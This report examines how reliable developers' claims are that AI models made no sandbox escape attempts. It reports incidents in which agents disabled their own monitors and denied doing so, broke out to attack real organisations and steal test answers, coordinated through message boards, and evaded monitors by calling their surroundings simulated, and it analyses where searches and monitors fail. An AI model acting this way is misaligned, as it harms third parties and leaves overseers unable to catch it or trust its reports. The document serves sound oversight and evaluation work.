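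If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run concerned shortcuts rather than escapes, but the danger for an escape report is similar. A developer who penalised talk of getting around a sandbox and then searched the reasoning for such talk could find less of it while the model's conduct got worse.

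Some newer models may reveal less in writing for other reasons. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, describes a technique called recurrent depth that allows GPT-6 Astra to work outside the sequential thinking typical of reasoning models. If so, the chain of thought may show less of what leads to an action. Developers may also be slow to notice such a change. Cheng points out that nobody knew at the release of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that it had unusually strong control over its chain of thought, because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

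### What a denial is worth

A model can also give a false account of something simple and recent. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 6 October an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was copying code from another project and took out its own monitor in the process. The agent then denied this to the programmer it was working with.

OpenAI had not determined whether these agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring, and the reason is still unknown (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*). The denial may have been a lie, or the agent may have failed to recognise what it had done. Either makes the agent's word less reliable, so someone deciding whether to trust the next denial has less need to know which it was.

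How much a denial should reassure a tester depends mostly on how often a model that did try to escape would admit it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model made an attempt, and that a model that made none would always deny it. If a model that did make one would deny it 87% of the time, then after hearing a denial the tester should still put the chance at about 8.8%:

(0.10 × 0.87) / (0.10 × 0.87 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.088

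The 87% is the share of ordinary answers in which Mythos 5 did not acknowledge possible harm. Acknowledging harm is different from admitting an escape attempt, so the result is only an illustration. If we use the 73% from its private answers instead, the chance that it tried to escape would be about 7.5%. But if the model admitted 95% of its attempts, a denial would be valuable evidence, because it would cut the chance to about 0.6%.

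Testers could measure the admission rate by taking runs in which the record shows that a model reached outside its sandbox, asking the model afterwards whether it did, and counting the honest answers. Siren would suit this well, since each of the recent models reached outside the sandbox in hundreds of Siren's scenarios. The rate might well be different in real use, particularly if the model recognised the question as a test, but it would help testers judge how much weight to give a denial.

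When an agent's recorded actions agree with its denial, most of the support usually comes from the actions. If a complete log shows that the agent never tried to access anything outside its boundary, the tester can conclude that it made no attempt without asking it. The agent's account is more useful when the log is ambiguous. Suppose the bird-counting agent says it thought the office's shared drive was part of its workspace. The log is some evidence against this, because the agent found the drive only by trying other connections after the sandbox refused its request. The tester could replay the run with a notice on the drive reserving it for staff. If the agent then left the drive alone, its explanation would gain support, as Opus 4.7's did. If it acknowledged the notice and copied the counts anyway, the tester should give the explanation little weight.

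A developer can also avoid the problem by presenting the model's statements only as things it wrote. In July, Anthropic could have written that its models went online through an open connection, attacked real systems, and mostly described those systems in their reasoning as part of the exercise. Anyone with the transcripts could have checked each part of that statement, and Anthropic would not have had to correct it in September.

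## Real incidents and searches of past records

In July, a search of Anthropic's records turned up transcripts of its models getting into other organisations' computers, which they had been doing for months without the company noticing. Without that search, Anthropic could not have re-examined the models' conduct in September. A report that a model made no escape attempts usually rests on a similar search, so its value depends on how many real attempts the search would have found.

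### How the 2026 incidents came to light

OpenAI's agents were trying to get online two months before they broke into Hugging Face. In a training run on 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent needed files from the internet and tried unsuccessfully to reach them through an internal service. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, partly by using notes that agents had left for one another on that service. An internal team saw some of this around the same time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. On-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

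A week later, the agents' activity took the service down. OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. The company made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were online again the next day. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help with their tasks. Willison (2026) says their aim was to "cheat on the test by stealing the answers".

Hugging Face noticed the breach first. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it shut the intruders out after two days and disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day.

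OpenAI has disclosed another case, involving a research model built to work for long periods. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the model broke out of its sandbox during internal use and posted results to a public code repository. Fortune (2026) adds that the same model also took part in the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI did not say when the other incidents took place, so outsiders can't tell how long the company took to notice them.

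The testing company Irregular built capture-the-flag tasks that should have had no internet access but did. In seven of Anthropic's runs on these tasks, Claude models attacked real systems. Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 outside machines, and the model used a credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs and deleted a user's account in the run that Anthropic studied most closely. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and got into one company's application.

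In the seventh run, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped it. It tried seven more times during the run, and also broke into a third party's system and read someone's personal information.

In a similar incident during Irregular's tests, an OpenAI model attacked a real website whose domain happened to match the name of an invented target. OpenAI also says that Irregular has reported related incidents involving other labs.

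AISI's incident happened during 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had no monitor on the test itself, so the alert came from its general security monitoring, where the security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

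| Case | First known activity | Discovered | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8 May (failed attempt to get online); 11 July (breach) | 19 July | Security alert about unusual account activity |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | 24 July | Search of old transcripts |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Gathering transcripts for an outside review |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | Not published | 29 July | Irregular told OpenAI |
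| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Security alert about unusual data transfers |

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to begin its search two days later. On 27 July, Anthropic told the contractor Irregular what it had found, and two days after that Irregular told OpenAI about the attack on the website. OpenAI may therefore have learned of that attack because it had disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

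Developers can't count on victims to notice, either. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

### What earlier tests and reviews had missed

Anthropic's routine checks of test records were unlikely to catch misalignment that its audits before release had missed. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but in general it used automated tools to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has not said how large the sample was. If it was a random 10%, even a perfect reviewer would have had about a 48% chance (0.9^7) of missing all seven harmful runs.

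The earlier auditors had also paid too little attention to tasks that an agent cannot finish. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board. A task the models had never solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one they had solved. Two of Anthropic's incidents began after the model lost access to its target, and in some of AISI's runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

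AISI's agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks don't explain all of the misbehavior. Still, a model's good record on solvable tasks is weak evidence about what it will do when it can't complete a task. Anthropic is now adding impossible tasks to its audits, along with runs of thousands of steps and settings with several agents.

AISI's own tests had shown that models were inclined to cheat, but the testers underestimated what this could lead to. On 21 July, four days before its incident began, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reports that every model it had checked for cheating sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. In one test, which a misconfiguration had made impossible, a model used an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security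 alert. AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access, and it acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### Anthropic's search of its records

Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It started on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. Because there were so many transcripts, it relied on an AI agent to search them.

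That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. When it scanned them, it found the fourth incident, which dated from January. The July report had said that the earliest incidents were from April.

The July search also depended on Anthropic's judgement about which runs might have had internet access. The incidents had happened because the company was wrong about that, so the same mistake could have kept relevant runs out of the search.

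In August, Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal tests of unreleased models. In the tests run inside its own sandbox software, it found no sandbox escapes, which it defined as exploiting a flaw to reach systems that should have been walled off. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these uses compromised systems outside the sandbox. Some of them might count as escape attempts under a broader definition. This is a fairly good example of a negative report, because Anthropic stated which tests the finding covers and disclosed the nearest thing to a counterexample.

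After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of subagents (agents to which another agent delegates work). A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity, which does not rule out less severe ones.

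The final search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the first, but assurance did not grow in proportion, because many of the added transcripts came from work less likely to produce such an incident than a hacking exercise with live internet access. The gain in assurance depends less on the number of transcripts than on how many risky runs the first search left out and how well the final search could detect an incident in them.

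iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that by early August AISI had also scanned about 40,000 of its past transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour that it had missed. The article does not report what the scan found, so it does not show whether AISI had missed any.

### Where a search can miss an attempt

A search finds an escape attempt only if the records include it, any filter lets it through, a grader recognises it, and a person understands what it means. If each step independently succeeded 90% of the time, the search would find about 66% of attempts. A developer that reports only its grader's accuracy leaves out the other three steps.

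The filter matters most in very large searches, because few of the records reach a grader. Anthropic's first scan looked for signs of internet access, so it was poorly suited to catching an agent that left its sandbox for another machine on the same internal network. The bird-counting agent's transcript would probably have passed the filter because it included a blocked request to the charity's website. If the agent had gone straight to the office's shared drive, the filter might have discarded the transcript, even though the agent would still have taken a colleague's unpublished counts.

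Almost all the transcripts a grader checks are innocent, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If a grader wrongly flagged one in a thousand of Anthropic's 9.2 million transcripts, people would have about 9,200 false alarms to read. A developer can reduce that number by having the grader flag only clearer cases, but it may then miss more real ones.

AISI revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It then tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many cases the monitor would miss. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its published cheating rates as lower bounds. Testing the monitor this way is good practice, but cheating that people can spot by hand may also be the easiest kind for a monitor to find.

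People can also overlook or dismiss what a monitor has found. OpenAI's June alert was accurate, and the responders worked out that the agents were using an internal service as a message board. But the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Anthropic had a related problem with its training environments, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its monitors as false alarms.

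A search also gets better at finding a type of behaviour once its designers have seen an example. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI used what it had learned to improve its monitor's recall (the share of real cases it finds) for the kinds of behaviour involved. It then found warning signs in old transcripts from a training run that contributed to the main model in the breach. Unauthorised messages between agents and attempts at complex cheating had both become more common during that run. However, the improvement may not help OpenAI find a kind of misbehaviour it has not yet seen.

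### A monitor misled by the model's reasoning

Anthropic tested whether its monitoring of internal agents would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. The monitor consists of Claude Opus 4.8, which reads transcripts after the fact, and a second-stage filter. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

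Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed this incident, even though a 1% flag rate over Mythos 5's nearly 1,900 actions comes to about 19 flags. Anthropic doesn't say how many flags would have been enough, but a few scattered through a long run are easy to mistake for false alarms.

Removing the reasoning from every transcript would not solve the problem. The monitor caught the internal research model's incident, but probably only because that model eventually noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it in its reasoning. When the monitor saw only the instructions, commands and results, it flagged nothing. Anthropic suggests that these alone make it hard to tell that the model had harmed anyone.

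A developer could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate a transcript if either pass flags it. That would have worked for both incidents, but it would take more computing and produce more false alarms.

The monitor did much better on Opus 4.7, flagging about half of its actions during the attack. Opus 4.7 had openly called its target real. This pattern is a problem for anyone relying on such a monitor, because a model that justifies harmful actions by deciding that nothing is real also produces the text that makes those actions look harmless. The monitor missed the incident that Anthropic considers the most worrying of the three.

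In other cases there may be no relevant reasoning to read. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about their cheating in the chain of thought. Opus 4.7, which can decide how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning before the action that counted as cheating.

Anthropic's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks the 7% figure may be low because that run looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode's instructions permit. Mythos 5 often tried to get around the blocks, but in Anthropic's limited tests it made only fairly simple changes and auto mode blocked it again.

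Anthropic also reports that its new real-time monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But it built the monitors after learning of the first three incidents, so catching those is weaker evidence than catching cases the designers had never seen.

### How many attempts a clean search could have missed

Suppose that a set of transcripts contains *N* escape attempts, and that a search finds each one independently with probability *r*, which is its recall. The chance of missing any one attempt is 1 − *r*, so the chance of missing all of them is:

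(1 − *r*)ᴺ

If the chance of missing all *N* attempts is below 5%, a clean search is reasonable evidence that there were fewer than *N*. With a recall of 50%, the chance of missing all of four attempts is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, and the chance of missing all of five is about 3.1%. A clean search is therefore compatible with up to four attempts at the 5% level. The table gives this limit for other levels of recall.

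| Recall | Most attempts compatible with finding none |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

For low recall the limit is roughly 3 divided by *r*, for the same reason that the upper bound on an attempt rate is about 3 divided by the number of clean runs. The recall limit applies to what testers can say about the runs they already have, whereas the bound on the attempt rate applies to what they can infer about future behaviour. A larger archive does not improve recall, so a search with 20% recall could miss 13 attempts whether it covers a thousand transcripts or 481 million.

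The limit also covers attempts of every severity together, but recall probably varies with severity. An agent that spends hours attacking a company gives a grader many chances to notice, while one that tries a forbidden connection once and gives up leaves only a line or two in the record. A search may therefore be quite good at ruling out disasters but poor at ruling out minor attempts.

Developers rarely publish the recall of these searches. Anthropic's final search gives some indication, because it found all four known incidents again. If its recall were *r*, the chance of that would be *r*⁴, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 47%. Its recall could therefore be only about one half, in which case it could have missed as many as four more incidents.

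Even 47% may be too high as a lower limit. Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search, and it knew about them only because earlier efforts had found them. An incident that was unusually hard to spot would be missing from the known cases, and the new search might well miss it too.

A better test would be to plant realistic examples of escape attempts among the transcripts, without telling the people running the search what the examples look like, and count how many they find. Finding all 20 of 20 planted examples would support a recall of at least 86% for attempts of that kind. The examples would need to include short and unsuccessful attempts, and attempts that the model explains away, because a search is most likely to miss these.

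### Why misses come in groups

The formula assumes that the search misses each attempt independently of the others, but this year's incidents give several reasons to doubt that. Anthropic's first search left out a set of transcripts, so it would have missed every incident in that set. Similarly, a filter that discards one type of crossing discards every example of it.

Attempts by the same model are also likely to resemble one another. Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for its target in four runs. If a model habitually describes its surroundings as simulated, and this misleads a monitor once, the same description will probably mislead the monitor again.

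Agents can also influence each other across runs that testers assume are separate. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another company's model had left in public. OpenAI's agents also shared discoveries on their message board, so one agent's success could lead to many similar attempts.

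A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a monitor finds 90% of a model's attempts if the model writes openly about what it is doing, and 10% if the model explains them away. A tester thinks that the model is equally likely to be of either kind. The average recall is 50%, so under the independence formula the chance of missing all of ten attempts would be about 0.1%. But the model is the same in every run, so the chance is really:

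0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 17%

With these figures, a clean search is compatible with up to 21 attempts, rather than up to four. If the monitor never caught the second kind of model, the chance of a clean search would be at least 50%, no matter how many attempts the model had made.

A second grader helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. Two AI graders that read the same transcript may both accept the same excuse, especially if they come from the same model family. A grader that sees only the agent's commands, or a record that does not come from the transcript, is more likely to catch what the first grader missed.

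### What network logs add

A network log is much simpler than a transcript. It usually records which machine made a connection, when, to what address and how much data it transferred. The log doesn't depend on whether the model thought the connection was real or whether a grader found the model's reasoning convincing.

Network logs are especially useful for a sandbox that should have no internet access, because a single outside connection shows that something is wrong. Someone checking the connections from Irregular's tests could have found the misconfiguration without reading anything Claude had written. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It now asks outside testers to monitor network activity along with the model's reasoning and actions.

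A log is harder to interpret when testers have allowed some access. AISI had given its agents internet access so they could download tools, and a list of connections alone doesn't show whether an agent downloaded a tool from a site or attacked the site. AISI's alert went off three days after the first unsanctioned action, because the transfers looked unusual. AISI is now building finer controls on what its agents can reach, and monitors that can block an action during a test.

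OpenAI had a similar difficulty, because its agents went online through a service that was allowed to download software from the internet. If a log lists a shared service as the source of a connection, it may not show which agent caused it, and investigators then need the transcripts to find out. The log is also less trustworthy if an agent could have taken control of the machine that keeps it, so testers should store it somewhere the agent can't reach.

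Network logs can also miss attempts that involve no network traffic, such as an agent trying to open a forbidden file on the computer that runs its sandbox. Logs of file access and account activity cover some of these cases. Unusual account activity triggered OpenAI's alert on 19 July, and activity inside its research network triggered the one in June.

Searching both logs and transcripts can find considerably more escape attempts than searching either alone, because the two searches tend to miss attempts for different reasons. If a transcript search finds 50% of attempts and logs reveal 80% of the ones it misses, the two together find 90%. If two graders each find 50% but miss the same attempts, they still find only 50% together.

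## Criticism of developers' own assessments, and outside checks

The logs and transcripts that could settle whether a model tried to escape usually belong to the company that built the model or to a tester working for it. The company also chooses what to test, how to count the results and what to publish. Critics have objected to each part of this arrangement, and people at the companies accept some of the objections.

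### A stake in the result

A developer benefits when its models look safe. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, thinks this incentive has affected how Anthropic describes its incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his list of complaints about the company, including that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

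Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. His reply listed decisions that had helped safety but hurt the business, such as delaying the release of Mythos. He also wrote that something would be wrong if people didn't harshly criticise companies of Anthropic's size almost every day.

A company can make costly decisions for safety and still accept a convenient explanation too quickly. The mistake in the letter made Anthropic look better, as did the one in its July statement about what Claude believed, which it corrected in September. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern. But unbiased mistakes should sometimes make a company look worse than it is, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence when an explanation favours the company offering it.

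### Who chooses the test and grades it

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She also points out that it is hard to tell whether training only taught a model to do well on the company's alignment benchmarks. Cotra worked on one of METR's investigations, but the views are her own.

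Anthropic's August finding of no sandbox escapes illustrates her first point, since it depended on the company's own definition of an escape. But there was no agreed definition for Anthropic to use instead.

Cotra wants outsiders to spend less effort verifying companies' current claims and more producing their own evidence. They would form hypotheses about a model's behaviour and look for creative ways to test them. For example, an outsider might investigate which kinds of task lead a model to look for a way out, rather than check whether the developer counted the model's escape attempts correctly.

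Developers also use their own models as graders. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in Anthropic's largest search, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of the risk from its models. In one simulation from a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. A grader that did this in a search for escape attempts could lower the count even if the tested model behaved no differently. Nobody has reported a grader doing this in a real search.

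Developers probably can't manage without AI graders. Six people who each read 500 transcripts a day, with no days off, would need more than eight years to get through 9.2 million. It matters more whether anyone independent has tried to fool the graders. According to METR's list of updates, one of its staff spent three weeks early this year attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent three weeks doing the same to OpenAI's monitoring. In both cases, the testers found previously unknown vulnerabilities. Such exercises don't measure recall, but they can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that a search would miss.

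Anthropic acknowledges another weakness in these assessments, that developers often write a test only after the incident it covers. Passing such a test mainly shows that a model is unlikely to repeat that incident. Anthropic has added tests based on the summer's incidents but says that other gaps probably remain. It responds that nobody yet knows how to build tests that give a representative picture of how a model will behave in use.

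Outsiders could help by writing scenarios that the developer doesn't see and so can't train on. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But a developer can train on a test that anyone can repeat. Testers could get most of the benefits of both hidden and repeatable tests by publishing their method and some of the scenarios and keeping the rest secret.

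### What a published transcript allows

Outsiders can't check a developer's reading of a transcript they have never seen. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

Anthropic published the transcript of Mythos 5's attack through PyPI so that others could build on its analysis. It deserves credit for this, because it considers that run the most worrying of its incidents. Readers can check whether the model kept calling its surroundings simulated, and judge whether the evidence it saw supported that. Other developers can run their own monitors on the transcript, with and without the model's reasoning, to see whether the same excuses mislead them.

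The transcript covers only one of the seven runs in which Claude models attacked real systems, so it can't show how often such behaviour occurs. Readers without access to the model also can't repeat the experiments that did the most to undermine the July explanation, in which Anthropic edited the transcript and restarted the model. A published transcript is therefore a good check on what a model did and wrote, but a weaker check on why it acted.

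Cotra gives three reasons for publishing as much evidence as possible. Companies rarely share details with competitors privately, so they learn about each other's methods mainly from what is public. Publishing would also let scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast than company employees do, help set standards. Finally, people could use the evidence to judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly one.

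### METR's review of the August risk report

On 20 October, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report. The section concerns catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intended. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and another that the report calls Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from very low in February.

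Anthropic supports the rating with eight numbered claims. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", or skill at doing harm unnoticed, and that the misalignment it already knows about should cause little harm. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects its behaviour generally. Hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, but Anthropic expects little harm from it. If something did go wrong, Anthropic thinks its monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe. The other claims are that it has considered enough of the ways harm could arise, and that there is little risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned.

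The claim about hidden, general misalignment is especially important for anyone relying on a clean test record. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking such misalignment very unlikely:

- its experience with earlier models;
- its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment;
- the particular training that these models received;
- its tests of their alignment.

Each reason alone supports a weaker conclusion, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger one, but only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start out even and each reason halves them. Four independent reasons would reduce the probability to about 6%. If all four relied on the same assumption, such as that misalignment would have shown up in tests, they might amount to only one reason, which would leave the probability at 33%. This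 assumption would be weaker if evaluation awareness were more common than Anthropic believes, a possibility it lists among its limitations.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of the risk report. They were checking Anthropic's account of its evidence, so they could not search the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to the company's feedback and says that none of its conclusions changed.

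METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so its conclusion may not hold for Anthropic's next model if that model is more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If Anthropic would probably have rated the risk "low" even with a considerably more dangerous model, the rating is weak evidence that its model was less dangerous. METR could still agree with the rating because the models' limited abilities gave it a separate reason to.

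The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version, however carefully, would have trusted the monitoring too much, which is a strong argument for outside access. A developer that has seen no escape attempts in its internal use is relying on its monitors to catch them, so weaker monitoring makes that result less reassuring.

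"Low risk" in METR's review means a low risk of catastrophe. By 15 July the earliest of Anthropic's incidents were months old, and the company had not yet found any of them. A rating of low catastrophic risk can be correct even though models have broken into several organisations' systems, so it can't be treated as a finding that no model tried to leave its sandbox.

METR had questioned Anthropic's evidence before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment assessment. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on the risk of models automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. In an updated review, METR anticipated changes to the report. Outside review can thus lead a company to improve its argument, but a better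 argument for the same conclusion doesn't make the model safer.

### METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents

METR separately agreed to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems. The terms, which Anthropic announced on 9 September, are much broader than those of the October review. METR gets wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

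With access to other transcripts, METR could look for incidents that Anthropic missed, as well as reinterpret the known ones. Anthropic's preparations for the review have already led to the discovery of the fourth incident.

If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. On 23 November, METR's list of updates contained no report on the incidents. The list is incomplete, because it leaves out METR's August report on the Hugging Face breach, but there is no sign of any published findings. Anthropic's own analysis of what Claude did, and why, is still the most detailed.

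Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor carried out the Hugging Face investigation and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach. They explained their methods in an appendix, but Cotra, one of the investigators, notes that they didn't publish their prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can.

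### The terms of outside access

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in its offices with company equipment and access to its internal tools. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can, however, require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

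In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which study the behaviour of AI models, and with Goodfire, which studies their internal workings. It described the agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders can see | The company's control over publication |
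|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR's November assessments of Anthropic | The internal risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact any non-public information |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | No veto, but narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

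The November assessments, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, show how much redaction can matter even when a company allows the conclusions to be published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which gives other researchers more reason to want to see it.

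In the companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this unwelcome judgement, so in this respect the arrangement worked.

METR had also secured the right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. This is valuable because readers at least know when important evidence is missing. METR included a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

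Evidence about escape attempts may be easier to publish than evidence about research speed, since it is less useful to a competitor. But a full description of how a model got out could help an attacker, so companies will have good reasons to remove some details. An evaluator could leave out the escape method and still publish the number of runs, the number of attempts, its definition of an attempt and how many planted examples its search found.

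Delaying a report can make it less useful, even if nothing is removed from it. If an assessor finds that a model tries to leave its sandbox, customers need to know before they give the model access to their systems. A finding published three months later may describe a model the company has already replaced.

A company's veto over publication does the most damage when outsiders don't know how many reviews it has commissioned. Suppose a safety report is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and a reviewer approves 90% of sound reports and 30% of unsound ones. If the company commissions one review, a favourable result raises the chance that the report is sound to 75%. Now suppose the company quietly commissions three independent reviews and publishes only a favourable one. At least one of the three would approve an unsound report about 66% of the time, so the published approval raises the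 chance to only about 60%. A company can avoid this doubt by announcing each review before it knows the result, as Anthropic did with METR's investigation of its incidents.

### Is METR independent enough?

Amodei compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority over the company that Anthropic can't take away.

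Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but that rule doesn't cover friendships. METR's record is more reassuring, because METR disclosed the ties itself and called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate while the company held a veto over the review. Friendship might still influence which questions an evaluator thinks to ask, and readers can't detect that from its published conclusions. Having several evaluators with different backgrounds would help. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with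 Hugging Face, which has first-hand experience with an escaped agent.

METR's small size is a constraint, but it could ease. In August METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, which should allow it to hire. Even a much larger team would have to rely on the company's search tools, though, because there are so many transcripts.

The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. METR is inside Anthropic by invitation, and Anthropic can withdraw that invitation, whereas a bank can't send its regulator's supervisors home. METR could publicize a withdrawal, and the potential embarrassment might deter Anthropic. This leverage would be weakest when the evidence was so damaging that Anthropic would rather accept the embarrassment.

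### The case for the developers

Even if they are biased, developers are best placed to find escape attempts because they hold the records and can rerun the models. Anthropic searched its own archive without waiting for a complaint, and the public might never have learned of its incidents otherwise.

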